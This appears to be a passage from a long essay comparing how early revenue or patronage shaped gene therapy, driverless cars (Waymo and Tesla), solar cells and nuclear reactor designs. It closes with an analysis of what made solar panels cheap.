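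The effect of Roctavian fades. According to *Roctavian withdrawal* (Di Minno and Peyvandi, 2026), follow-up of six to seven years found lasting protection in many patients, but factor VIII levels declined, and doctors cannot predict how long the treatment will last in a particular person. Patients cannot repeat the treatment if it wears off, and they may not benefit from a better gene therapy that uses a similar virus. Waiting is therefore sensible for patients whose current drug works. HemAware, a magazine for people with bleeding disorders, describes many patients with haemophilia A who are waiting.

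Companies and doctors disagree about how far patients are to blame for the low uptake of haemophilia gene therapy. Pfizer dropped Beqvez in February 2025, citing limited interest. In their *Call to Action*, the haemophilia societies ISTH, EAHAD and WFH reject such claims as misleading and blame uncertain long-term results, problems with payment and fragmented health systems. *Why is the uptake of gene therapy in hemophilia less than expected?* (Pierce, Skinner and colleagues, 2025) puts more weight on the science, arguing that researchers never understood AAV well enough and that factor IX treatments have lasted better than factor VIII ones.

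The biological and structural barriers are hard to separate, although Di Minno and Peyvandi conclude that they are "not biological but structural". Insurers struggle to pay for a one-time treatment partly because its biology is unpredictable. Sales fit this explanation. Hemgenix, a haemophilia B treatment whose effect has been stable, earned about three times as much as Roctavian, which treats haemophilia A, even though haemophilia A is three to four times as common.

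Despite its durability, Hemgenix was not a success. CSL's head of US operations estimated in late 2025 that 800 Americans were eligible, and just over 50 had received it, according to Fierce Pharma's *ASH*. *Recent Advances in Gene Therapy for Hemophilia* reports that clotting factor for a person with haemophilia B can cost up to $450,000 a year. Even compared with that maximum, Hemgenix takes nearly eight years to pay for itself, longer than the five years of results from its main trial. Manufacturing problems also caused a worldwide shortage in March 2026, according to Fierce Pharma's *CSL warns of supply shortfall, treatment delays for hemophilia gene therapy Hemgenix*.

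Companies have been leaving the field. Pfizer dropped Beqvez, its last gene therapy, and the pioneer bluebird bio sold itself cheaply to private equity firms despite having three approved products (pharmaphorum, *Pfizer drops Beqvez, leaving its gene therapy cupboard bare*). In February 2026 BioMarin withdrew Roctavian for reasons unrelated to safety or efficacy, after finding nobody suitable to take it over (BioMarin, 2026).

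### Reaching a goal and keeping customers

Gene therapy shows that a technology can reach a difficult goal without early revenue. Revenue might have sped up its progress, but probably not in the 1990s, when NIH and investors were already funding a hundred trials. The review panel wanted more basic research, and nobody yet had a virus that was both safe and effective.

Paying customers might have helped gene therapy more after the deaths. In the 1980s plasma products infected thousands of people with HIV and hepatitis, a far worse disaster than anything in gene therapy. But patients still needed clotting factor, and manufacturers had the income and a strong reason to make it safer. In the early 2000s no patients depended on gene therapy, so investors could leave.

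The rival's early sales hurt gene therapy most once the therapy was ready. When scientists first copied the clotting genes, a one-time treatment would have replaced frequent infusions of a product that could carry deadly viruses. By 2022, gene therapy had to compete with a drug injected under the skin as rarely as once a month. Each improvement left less for gene therapy to add, much as the drug leaves less for the vaccine to add in the epidemic example of Bryan, Lemus and Marshall.

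Gene therapies have sold better where the alternatives are poor. Babies with the most severe form of spinal muscular atrophy usually die by the age of two without treatment, and no drug existed until 2016, according to *Gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy* (2021). Zolgensma, a gene therapy for the disease, had sales of about $1.2 billion in 2024. It has a strong competitor in Roche's Evrysdi, a conventional drug that had sales of CHF 1,757 million in 2025.

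Developers are still winning approvals for gene therapies for diseases with few or no other treatments. In September 2026, Ultragenyx set a price of $3.95 million for Fayuvi, the first treatment for Sanfilippo syndrome type A, a fatal childhood disease (Adamou, 2026, *Ultragenyx sets $3.95m list price for fatal rare disease therapy*). A month earlier, the company had won approval for another gene therapy, which also earned it a voucher it can sell (Jensen, 2026, *Ultragenyx, after setbacks, nabs first gene therapy approval*). The voucher entitles its holder to a faster FDA review of a different drug. A company receives it for winning approval, whether or not anyone buys the treatment.

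Poor sales can still hold back the next version. Di Minno and Peyvandi report that when companies withdrew earlier gene therapies, work on the same approach often slowed and sometimes stopped. Better viruses might keep the treatment's effect from fading, but investors who watched Roctavian fail may be less willing to pay for their development than they were in 2018.

### Treatments for a single patient

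One gene-editing treatment had almost no market because it was made for a single patient, KJ Muldoon, an American baby with a rare disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. Researchers designed it for his mutation in about six months, and doctors in Philadelphia gave it to him in 2025. It corrected a single letter of DNA and was carried to the liver in tiny fat particles instead of a virus, so he could have more than one dose. He was on the list for a liver transplant, and the FDA cleared the plan after one week of review, according to OTS's *FDA's Plausible Mechanism Pathway for Personalized Therapies* (2026). NIH grants supported the work, and several companies contributed materials and expertise.

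In February 2026 the FDA published draft guidance for such cases, following a November 2025 article by its officials, according to Ropes & Gray's *Rare Disease in Focus at FDA* (2026). A developer normally has to compare patients who receive a treatment with others who do not, which is impossible when only a handful of people have the disease. Under the draft framework, the developer must identify the specific genetic or molecular fault, show how it causes the disease and aim the treatment directly at that cause, according to AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026). The draft is not binding, and McDermott's *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies* states that the usual legal standards for safety and effectiveness still apply.

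Regulators can also change their minds. By June the FDA was reversing rejections made under its former head, Marty Makary, that seemed to contradict earlier agreements with companies (Gardner, 2026, *Regenxbio to resubmit gene therapy as FDA backtracks on another drug rejection*). A firm with other products can wait out the delay caused by a rejection more easily than one with nothing to sell.

The new rules should make individual treatments cheaper to approve, but one patient cannot repay the cost of developing a drug. The best hope of lowering that cost is to reuse work across treatments. For many liver diseases, researchers can keep the same editing enzyme and fat particles and change only the strand of RNA that guides the enzyme to the fault. Most of the work for one patient could therefore carry over to the next, even if patrons have to pay for the first few treatments.

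## Driverless cars

Two groups of engineers have spent more than a decade trying to build a car that needs no driver. One group sells driver assistance, software that steers and brakes while a person watches the road, and tries to improve it until nobody has to watch. The American carmaker Tesla is the best-known example. The other group works on fully driverless cars from the start and has almost nothing to sell until they work. Google chose this route in 2009 with the project that became Waymo, now owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

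This comparison is closer to a natural experiment than the others because both groups wanted the same capability in the same years and could buy much the same computers. It is still imperfect, because Google started several years before Tesla sold any driver assistance and the two companies disagree about sensors.

Waymo arrived first by a wide margin. Its minivans began driving on public roads in Arizona with nobody at the wheel in mid-October 2017, according to the Colorado Department of Transportation's *Waymo First to Put Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Roads*. It opened a fully driverless taxi service in Phoenix in 2020. Tesla's taxis started in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with company employees on board to supervise. In August 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) still reported only that the fleet there seemed to be running without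 employees on board.

### How the two designs differ

Engineers grade automation by level. At level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. At level 4, the car drives itself within a set area and nobody has to be ready to take over. If Tesla's level 2 system, Full Self-Driving, runs a red light, the driver is legally responsible. A Waymo passenger can't take over, so Waymo is responsible if its car makes the same mistake.

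Tesla's system uses only cameras and works out distances from the images. Waymo adds radar and lidar, which measures distance in daylight or darkness by timing pulses of laser light. A pulse that returns after 200 billionths of a second has travelled 60 metres, so the object is 30 metres away. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the combination of sensors indispensable.

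The need to sell cars early probably influenced Tesla's choice of cameras over lidar. When Google began, a suitable lidar cost about $75,000, more than most cars, and no carmaker could have put one in a family saloon. Google was able to use lidar because it was not selling the car. But a company that sells camera-based assistance can add other sensors later. Mobileye, an Israeli firm that supplies such assistance to many carmakers, adds lidar and radar to the driverless version of its system.

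Waymo also makes a detailed map of each city before it carries passengers there, while Tesla's software relies mainly on live camera images. Waymo learns from its own fleet and from billions of simulated miles. Tesla learns from its customers' cars, which drive far more miles than Waymo's fleet, but with a person behind the wheel to prevent the worst mistakes.

Waymo thinks that last difference matters most. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) quotes the company's view that improving driver assistance until it becomes full autonomy is a "false summit", because software learns some things only by driving with no human to fall back on. Waymo has an interest in saying so, but some arithmetic supports it. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* describes an independent study that found 4.06 crashes per million miles for human drivers, or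 one every 246,000 miles. Suppose an assistance system makes one serious mistake every 10,000 miles. An owner who drives 12,000 miles a year would have to correct it about once every ten months and might reasonably think the software was finished. If every uncorrected mistake led to a crash, the software driving alone would crash about 25 times as often as a human driver.

### The product Google turned down

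Google once planned to sell driver assistance too. Around 2012, it was working on a system that would drive on motorways while the owner stayed ready to take over. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, later described this as a quick way to get to market, according to Gulf Times' *Google ditches autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*.

Google tried the system on its own employees in 2013 and filmed them. They put on makeup, fiddled with their phones and fell asleep at up to 56 miles per hour, according to *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (Dave, 2017). An alarm could call them back to the wheel, but they weren't ready to take over because they no longer knew what was happening around the car. Krafcik called the footage "pretty scary". The company dropped the product a couple of days after the napping incident, according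 to CleanTechnica (2017), and decided to work only on cars that would never need a person's help.

Better software makes the attention problem worse, because drivers who rarely have to step in have less reason to watch the road. Google concluded that improving the motorway product would not turn it into a driverless car and would endanger people in the meantime. It could afford to turn the money down because it had advertising revenue. A small company with the same videos and six months of cash left might have decided differently.

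Tesla brought out a similar product, Autopilot, in 2015, and some of its customers stopped paying attention to the road, as Google's employees had. In 2016 an owner died in Florida when his car drove into the side of a lorry and neither he nor the software braked. In 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the checks on drivers' attention. Google had been right about the danger, but Tesla went on selling the system to customers who were willing to buy it anyway.

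### What each route earned

Waymo's income is still small for its size. *Waymo Production Autonomous Driving Deployment*, a set of personal notes on the company, puts its revenue in February 2026 at about $355 million a year. Investors put $16 billion into Waymo that month, including $13 billion from Alphabet. Waymo would have needed 45 years to earn that much from fares at its February rate. By November it was giving more than half a million rides a week, which comes to about $470 million a year at the notes' average fare of $18.

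Tesla has had customers throughout. A Chinese report on its results, Su's *Tesla Speeds Up Its Break with the "Old Story"* (2026), gives 1.74 million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving in the third quarter of 2026, 67 percent more than a year earlier. In North America, more than three quarters of newly delivered cars came with a subscription. If every subscription brought in $99 a month, the American price at the start of the year, the total would be about $2 billion a year. The true figure is probably lower, because some owners bought the software outright years ago. Tesla spent $2.76 billion on research in that quarter alone, though this also covered robots and chips.

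The assistance route earned several times as much as the direct route but reached driverless service about six years later. Tesla's money also came early enough to help, since the company was selling cars and Autopilot while Waymo was still testing its minivans. Waymo's parent company made up for the missing revenue, and Waymo's engineers could spend all their time on driverless operation.

### The patrons who stopped paying

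Waymo is the survivor of a large field, and its success says little about patrons in general unless one also counts the others. These are the best-known American projects that aimed at full driverlessness with a patron's money:

| Project | Main patrons | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Alphabet | Driverless taxis since 2020 |
| Uber's self-driving unit | Uber | Sold in 2020 |
| Argo AI | Ford, Volkswagen | Closed in 2022 |
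| Apple's car project | Apple | Cancelled in 2024 |
| Cruise | General Motors, Honda, SoftBank, Microsoft | Taxi service abandoned in 2024 |
| Zoox | Amazon | Driverless rides in Las Vegas since 2025 |
| Motional | Hyundai | Driverless rides in Las Vegas since December 2026 |

Four of the seven are gone. Uber's unit never recovered from an accident in Arizona in 2018, when a test car killed a woman crossing the road with her bicycle. The car's paid safety driver was looking at a phone. Argo had no comparable accident, but Ford, which had invested in it, decided that profitable driverless cars were too far off and wrote down its investment by $2.7 billion.

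Cruise came closest to Waymo. It reached a valuation of $30 billion, and in 2023 it had about 400 cars in San Francisco and 200 in Texas and Arizona, according to the blog post *Self-driving cars aren’t nearly a solved problem*. It was already charging the public for driverless rides. That October, a car with a human driver knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her and dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits. General Motors stopped funding the taxis a little over a year later, after spending more than $10 billion.

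Ford and General Motors both moved their engineers from driverless cars to driver assistance, which was an easier goal and could be sold sooner, in the cars they already made. Both companies had another business to run, and they were quick to prefer the earlier income.

Nearly every large carmaker sells some form of driver assistance, but most show no sign of turning it into a driverless taxi. In the United States, only Tesla has done so on any scale. Makers of driver assistance have been even less likely to produce a driverless taxi than patron-funded projects have been to survive.

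### The position in late 2026

Waymo has about 3,000 cars and runs in 11 American cities. California accounts for most of its business. It completed 1,528,823 rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Nearly half of the miles it drives in the state are without a passenger, which is expensive.

Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June and found that its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, November 2026). The difference was 841 crashes, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That implies about 185 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026, or 0.7 per million miles against 3.8. These are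 Waymo's own calculations, but the independent study, which covered about 50 million miles and counted crashes differently, found a 68 percent reduction.

Despite Waymo's low crash rate, California barred its cars from motorways on 11 November, after several had driven into a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless motorway rides across the country, for the second time that year. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, November 2026) reports two recalls, one of which still has no fix. Motorways, where Google's abandoned product would have started, remain hard for a car with no driver to take over.

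Tesla's numbers are less clear. *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) puts its fleet at over 1,300 cars in early December, nearly all in Texas and Florida, which have looser rules than most states. The fleet includes the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, which so far runs only in Austin and Dallas and is due in Miami on 10 December. Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas by late November, but riders had spotted only 518 of them, according to *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026). So Tesla probably has between 500 and 1,300 cars that carry passengers with nobody supervising.

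Miles driven are a better comparison than the number of cars. Tesla's driverless cars drove 558,000 miles in their best week up to late October, while Waymo's averaged 3.9 million a week in the spring, according to Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*. In Austin alone, Tesla was slightly ahead, with 438,000 miles in its latest week to Waymo's 406,000, though Waymo's figure is again a spring average.

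### How Tesla could still win

Waymo's lead matters less if the goal is a cheap driverless car that works almost everywhere. Andrej Karpathy, who once ran Tesla's AI work, defines the goal as self-driving so widespread that people no longer need a driving licence. Nobody has achieved that yet, and Tesla may be better placed than Waymo to do so.

Tesla's unsupervised robotaxi mileage has been growing very fast. The company reported 380,000 unsupervised miles in July (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*) and a million at the start of September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). The total was nearly two million by the end of the month. In December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, without explaining whether these included supervised ones. If they were all unsupervised, the fleet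 must have averaged almost 900,000 miles a week since September, which is possible if the autumn's growth continued. Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million miles, though it counted test miles and had to invent much of the technology.

Tesla can also build cars cheaply and in large numbers. The Cybercab costs $29,990, according to Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Su reports that the Texas factory has the equipment to make more than 125,000 a year, about forty times Waymo's fleet. If cameras turn out to be safe enough, Tesla could put more cars on the road in a month than Waymo has in total. General progress in AI helps Tesla, because better software can make better use of the same cameras. Waymo can use better software too, but it has less to gain on cost.

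The assistance business would then have helped Tesla in ways that a comparison of dates can miss. It gave the company factories, huge amounts of driving data and millions of owners who already pay for the software every month.

Safety is the largest uncertainty. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told shareholders on 3 December that he knew of "zero injuries" from the taxis. At the rates in Waymo's analysis, human drivers would have had about 38 injury crashes in 10 million miles, and Waymo's cars about seven. Zero would be far better than Waymo's rate if all those miles were driverless and the count is complete, but the figure comes from Tesla itself. The July claim of no notable incidents was much weaker evidence, because human drivers would have had only one or two injury crashes in 380,000 miles.

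The promise of a car that can go anywhere also looks less certain than it did. Musk told the same meeting that Tesla has to expand carefully and check for especially dangerous junctions and complicated railway crossings, according to ifeng Tech's *Musk on the Problems of Driverless Taxis* (2026). That sounds much like how Waymo enters a city. When a Cybercab gets stuck, Tesla's staff drive it out by remote control, and the company has not finished the software that would let private owners do the same. Meanwhile, Waymo's latest sensors cost a fraction of the previous set, and it recently opened in four cities on one day.

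Many of the cars Tesla sold while developing self-driving technology may never operate without a driver. From 2016 the company told buyers that their cars had all the hardware they would need to drive themselves. About four million have a computer called HW3, and Musk has said that a fault in its chip leaves it with an eighth of the memory bandwidth of its successor, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*. Those cars will probably need a new computer before they can drive without their owners.

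## Solar cells and nuclear reactors

Solar cells and nuclear reactors had early customers, but for long periods these were governments or buyers they subsidized. Such sales are partly intermediate payoff, like Tesla's sales of driver assistance to private customers, and partly patronage, like Waymo's funding from its parent company. The maker has to deliver something that works, but the buyer hardly minds the price. A series of these buyers helped make solar power one of the cheapest sources of electricity in the world. In nuclear power, the US Navy's orders gave one type of reactor an early lead that it still holds, and people still argue about whether a better type lost out.

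### Satellites, oil rigs and calculators

A solar cell is a thin slice of semiconductor, usually silicon, in which light knocks electrons loose and drives them round a circuit. Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, made the first practical one in 1954. One of its inventors, Daryl Chapin, calculated that a one-watt cell cost $286, so powering an average American house would take $1.43 million worth of cells, according to Invention & Technology's *Solar Power*. His colleague Gordon Raisbeck expected the cells to sell anyway, "in inaccessible places where no lines go".

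The first such place was space. The Navy planned to run its Vanguard 1 satellite on batteries alone, until Hans Ziegler, an Army engineer, got solar cells added. IEEE Spectrum's *Photovoltaics in Satellites* describes the satellite as a 1.46-kilogram sphere, launched in March 1958, with six cells that together produced one watt. The batteries failed after three months, but the cells kept a transmitter running until 1964. Satellite builders could pay about $300 a watt because the panels were a small part of a mission's cost and nobody could change a battery in orbit. They also wanted better cells, and one supplier, Hoffman Electronics, raised the share of sunlight its cells converted from 8 to 14 percent in about two years. But satellites needed only 50 to 100 kilowatts of cells a year in the 1960s and 1970s, less than one large supermarket roof can hold today.

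The next customers were on Earth, in places power cables didn't reach, and they needed no subsidy. According to Pacific Standard's *Solar Cells From Space to Earth*, the first commercial use was powering horns and lights on oil rigs in the Gulf of Mexico, where batteries were expensive to install and dispose of. The batteries in a Coast Guard buoy cost more than the buoy. Exxon set up a company for this market in 1973 and made its cells from silicon wafers that chip makers had rejected, which were much cheaper than the ones used in space.

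Calculators came next. They made the Japanese firm Sanyo the world's largest maker of solar cells by 1986, but little of this work transferred directly to power generation. Calculator cells used a thin film of silicon that works well under indoor lighting and converts sunlight less efficiently than the crystalline silicon on most roofs. (Sanyo later used thin films to improve its crystalline cells, so the effort was not wasted.)

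These markets kept the industry alive but did not bring it close to competing with power stations. The American oil company ARCO put more than $200 million into solar cells and became the world's largest producer, but it never made a profit and sold the business in 1990. Oil had become cheap again, and the US government had cut its research funding. Construction Physics' *How did Solar Power Get Cheap?* attributes the end of American leadership in solar research in the mid-1980s to the same causes.

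### Subsidised roofs and Chinese factories

Japan began to subsidise solar panels on private houses in 1994. Shin writes in *Preparing a Solar Take-Off* that the subsidy halved the upfront cost, though other accounts put the reduction at a third. Rogol (2007) reports in *Why did the solar power sector develop quickly in Japan?* that yearly installations rose from 7 megawatts in 1994 to 223 in 2003, and production from 16 to 364. The government lowered the subsidy in steps as panels got cheaper and ended it in 2005.

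Money does not fully explain why people took part. Only one application in five or six received the subsidy, and in 2003 solar electricity still cost 40 yen per kilowatt-hour, compared with 22 yen for ordinary electricity. Shin thinks familiarity with rooftop solar equipment helped, since Japanese households had bought 3.7 million solar water heaters by the end of the 1960s.

Germany went much further in 2000. Its law required grid companies to buy solar electricity at a fixed price for twenty years, initially about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, and to pass the cost on to electricity customers. A household or farmer could therefore use the contract to get a bank loan for the panels. The Green Party had used its place in the governing coalition to demand the policy, according to the climate writer Bill McKibben in Scientific American. WPR's *Circuitous path toward affordable solar energy*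 puts the total cost of the price support at about $200 billion.

The guarantee quadrupled the market for solar panels, according to *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (Nemet, 2019), which summarizes interviews with 75 people in 18 countries. German engineering firms responded by designing machines specifically for making panels. Chinese entrepreneurs, almost all of whom had trained in Australia, then built factories that could each make a gigawatt of panels a year, often with German equipment and at first mainly for European customers. German electricity users thus paid for much of the growth of the Chinese industry, and some German manufacturers, including the former market leader Q-Cells, went bankrupt. China has also been the largest market since 2013.

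| Period | Main new buyers | Approximate price per watt | Who bore the extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1958 | Satellites | $300 (mid-1950s) | Space and defence budgets |
| 1970s and 1980s | Rigs, buoys, calculators | $80 (mid-1970s), $10 (late 1980s) | Nobody; solar was the best option |
| 1994–2005 | Japanese roofs | $4 (2001) | Taxpayers and willing households |
| From 2000 | German roofs and farms | $1 (2011) | Electricity users |
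| From 2013 | Chinese solar farms | 40 cents (2017), 10 cents (2024) | At first the state, now often nobody |

Each group of buyers was larger than the last and willing to pay less. Solar cells could be sold to each group in turn partly because they work at any size. Nemet's *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* estimates that the largest installations are a billion times larger than the smallest. Fusion has no small product comparable to the solar-powered calculator.

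Solar panels generated 1.2 terawatt-hours in 2000 and 333 in 2016, when they supplied 1.3 percent of the world's electricity. In 2024 they generated about 2,100 terawatt-hours, or 7 percent, and in the first half of 2025 their share was close to 9 percent.

### Wright's law

Costs that fall as production grows often follow a rule named after the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright, who described it in 1936. Under Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative output, meaning everything anyone has ever made, lowers the unit cost by the same percentage. As a formula,

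C(x) = C(1) × x^(−b),

where x is cumulative output, C(1) the cost of the first unit, and b a number that shows how fast costs fall. A doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the saving per doubling, called the learning rate, is 1 − 2^(−b). For a learning rate of 20 percent, b is about 0.32. If the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64 and the eighth about $51. The 1,024th, after ten doublings, costs less than $11.

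Doubling total production from one unit to two takes one sale, but doubling it from a million to two million takes a million sales. A small early market such as satellites can therefore lower costs a lot, whereas later reductions need demand on the scale of a whole country.

The cost of solar panels has at times followed the law closely. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, put it at $4.08 per watt in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars. Total installed capacity worldwide grew 62-fold over that period, from about 1.6 gigawatts at the end of 2001 to 100 at the end of 2012. That is nearly six doublings, and at a learning rate of 20 percent the law predicts a 2012 cost of $1.08, the same as the actual figure.

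The match was worse afterwards. Installed capacity passed 2,000 gigawatts in 2024, after 4.3 more doublings. At the same rate, prices would have been about 41 cents, but they were around 10 cents, partly because Chinese companies had built too many factories and were selling panels at a loss.

Even a perfect fit would not show that production causes the savings, because cheaper panels also attract more buyers. And if output doubles every two years, a cost decline of 20 percent per doubling looks the same as a decline of 11 percent a year that would have happened regardless of sales. This problem affects *How the kidnapping of a solar energy pioneer impacted the cost of renewable energy and the climate crisis* (2023), which uses Wright's law to estimate what solar power would cost if the American inventor George Cove had not lost his solar business after a kidnapping in the early twentieth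 century. The estimate assumes that selling Cove's devices would have brought the same savings decades before anyone had a silicon cell.

The law also does not hold for every technology. American nuclear power stations became more expensive as the industry gained experience, partly because safety rules tightened and builders kept changing the designs.

### Why the Navy chose water

Most reactors need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more easily, and every power reactor needs a coolant to carry heat away. Ordinary water, which engineers call light water, can do both jobs, but it absorbs some of the neutrons. Its fuel must therefore be enriched, which means raising the share of the type of uranium that splits easily. Graphite and heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron, absorb far fewer neutrons, so reactors that use them can run on natural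 uranium. For this reason, Britain and France began with gas-cooled graphite reactors, and Canada with heavy water. The United States already had enrichment plants from its bomb programme, so it could choose light water.

The Navy wanted a reactor for submarines because they have to stay underwater for weeks, without air for an engine. Water slows neutrons over a short distance, so the core can be small enough to fit in a hull. In a pressurised-water reactor, water at about 155 times atmospheric pressure stays liquid at over 300 °C. It heats a separate circuit of water, which boils and drives a turbine. The first such submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea in January 1955 under a programme run by the naval officer Hyman Rickover.

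He also tried a reactor cooled by liquid sodium in a second submarine, the *Seawolf*. Sodium carries heat well without high pressure, but it burns on contact with water, and the steam equipment leaked. The Navy replaced that reactor with a pressurised-water one after less than two years of service. This was a fair test of the two coolants for submarine use, and water worked better.

The submarine work led almost directly to civilian power stations. In 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency in charge of American nuclear research, gave Rickover the job of building the first large one, at Shippingport. He and his contractor, Westinghouse, adapted a reactor designed for an aircraft carrier. General Electric developed a simpler version in which the water boils inside the reactor. From 1963 the two companies sold about a dozen stations at fixed prices and lost hundreds of millions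 of dollars on them, expecting to recover the money from later orders. Here the companies with the head start sold below cost, a tactic that Liebowitz and Margolis argued could win customers for the owner of a promising latecomer.

Public money helped throughout. The US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) reports that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) accounted for about 20 percent of federal research spending just after the war and 10 percent by the early 1960s. Around 40 percent of the AEC's share went to power reactors, which therefore received roughly 4 to 8 percent of all federal research spending. A 1957 law also limited what operators would have to pay after an accident. The study estimates that this protection was worth at least as much as the AEC's whole civilian reactor research budget from 1954 to 1972, though the value is very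 uncertain.

### Did a worse reactor win?

In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan uses this history to illustrate Arthur's model of competing technologies. He argues that light water, though widely thought inferior, dominates because the Navy adopted it early and developed it heavily. By the time gas-cooled, heavy-water and other designs were ready for the market, light water had more operating experience, more trained engineers and more suppliers, and each new order added to its lead. More than four fifths of the world's power reactors now use light water.

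Light water's dominance is beyond dispute, but its inferiority is much harder to show. Some rival designs did get serious funding outside the United States. Britain started building an advanced gas-cooled station at Dungeness in 1965 and got no electricity from it until 1983. France gave up its own gas-cooled design in 1969 and bought a licence from Westinghouse. Canada's heavy-water reactors have worked well and don't need enriched fuel, but the heavy water itself is expensive. Cowan can reply that all of these designs were competing with one that had already received years of American funding. Still, nobody has shown that a gas-cooled or heavy-water industry of the same size would have produced cheaper power. *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018), an essay that cites Cowan, says that light water blocked designs that were "both safer and more economical", but these experiences don't support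 so strong a claim.

The safety argument is stronger. A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive. Just after shutdown, this heat is about 6 or 7 percent of full power, or roughly 200 megawatts in a large station. If a light-water reactor loses its cooling, the fuel can melt, as it did at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that dependence on light-water reactors discouraged engineers from developing safer types, even after severe accidents.

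### The molten-salt reactor

One alternative dissolves the uranium in hot liquid salt, which serves as both fuel and coolant. The salt boils at around 1,400 °C, so the reactor can run at 650 °C without high pressure. If the salt overheats, it expands, which pushes some of the uranium out of the core and slows the reaction. A fan keeps a plug of salt frozen in a pipe below the core. If the power fails, the fan stops, the plug melts and the fuel drains into tanks that lose heat without pumps.

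The molten-salt reactor also had military backing. In the 1950s the US Air Force wanted a nuclear-powered bomber, and in 1954 Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran a small molten-salt reactor as a step toward an engine. The government cancelled the bomber in 1961, when long-range missiles had made it pointless, whereas the Navy kept ordering nuclear submarines. Oak Ridge turned to designing reactors for power plants and ran a second molten-salt reactor from 1965 to 1969, which produced about 7 megawatts of heat but did not generate electricity.

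The molten-salt reactor worked well, though engineers later found fine cracks in the metal that had touched the salt. Anyone repairing it also had to deal with pipes full of highly radioactive fuel, whereas a light-water reactor keeps most of its radioactive material sealed inside metal rods. The AEC had put most of its money into a sodium-cooled reactor that would breed new fuel, and did not want to fund a competitor. It stopped the molten-salt programme in 1973, revived it briefly and ended it for good in 1976. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, lost his post in the same period, after pressing the AEC on the safety of light-water reactors, a type he had helped to invent. The sodium-cooled breeder was never finished either.

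As of 2026, no molten-salt reactor sells electricity. China has run a 2-megawatt experimental one in Gansu province since 2023 and has added thorium, a possible alternative to uranium, to its fuel. In the United States, Kairos Power has been building a test reactor at Oak Ridge that uses solid fuel and molten salt only as a coolant. Gas-cooled designs are further along, and China opened a commercial station of that kind in 2023. Half a century after Oak Ridge's experiment, the safety features of the molten-salt design are still promising in theory but untested at the size of a power station, so it remains unclear whether the world would have a safer reactor if the Navy had chosen differently.

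### Did policy make solar cheap?

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, an AI safety researcher, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in an online discussion about whether solar power is an encouraging precedent for replacing a harmful technology with a safer one. Gietelink Oldenziel called solar the best example of this strategy but objected that it still supplied only about 2 percent of the world's energy. More importantly, he suspected that subsidies had done little compared with general technical progress and ordinary economic incentives, and he asked for proof that they had mattered. Habryka replied that solar and wind had made a huge difference and that the strategy had plainly worked, noting that renewables had reached about 40 percent in the European Union.

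Habryka's figure was for electricity and included hydropower, while Gietelink Oldenziel was counting all energy, most of which people still use as fuel for heating, transport and industry. Electricity is about a fifth of the energy people use, so 7 percent of electricity is only about 1.5 percent of energy. But solar's share of electricity rose more than fivefold between 2016 and 2024, doubling every three or four years, and it will soon be large if it keeps growing at that rate.

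The question about subsidies is more important, and the cost study by Kavlak and colleagues provides the best evidence on it. They wrote an equation for the cost of a panel based on its materials, its efficiency and the size of the factory, then calculated how much changes in each had saved. Between 1980 and 2012, efficiency rose from 8 to 15.2 percent, enough to nearly halve the cost per watt of everything in the panel. A typical factory grew from 1 megawatt a year to 1,000. In their equation, a factory ten times as large spends 46 percent less per panel on labour, power and equipment.

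They then assigned each saving to research, to larger scale or to learning by doing, which they define narrowly as small improvements from routine production. The figures for the two shorter periods below follow from their breakdown:

| Share of the cost reduction (%) | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, public and private | 61 | 43 | 59 |
| Larger scale | 19 | 47 | 22 |
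| Learning by doing | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Other, mainly cheaper silicon from the chip industry | 13 | 4 | 12 |

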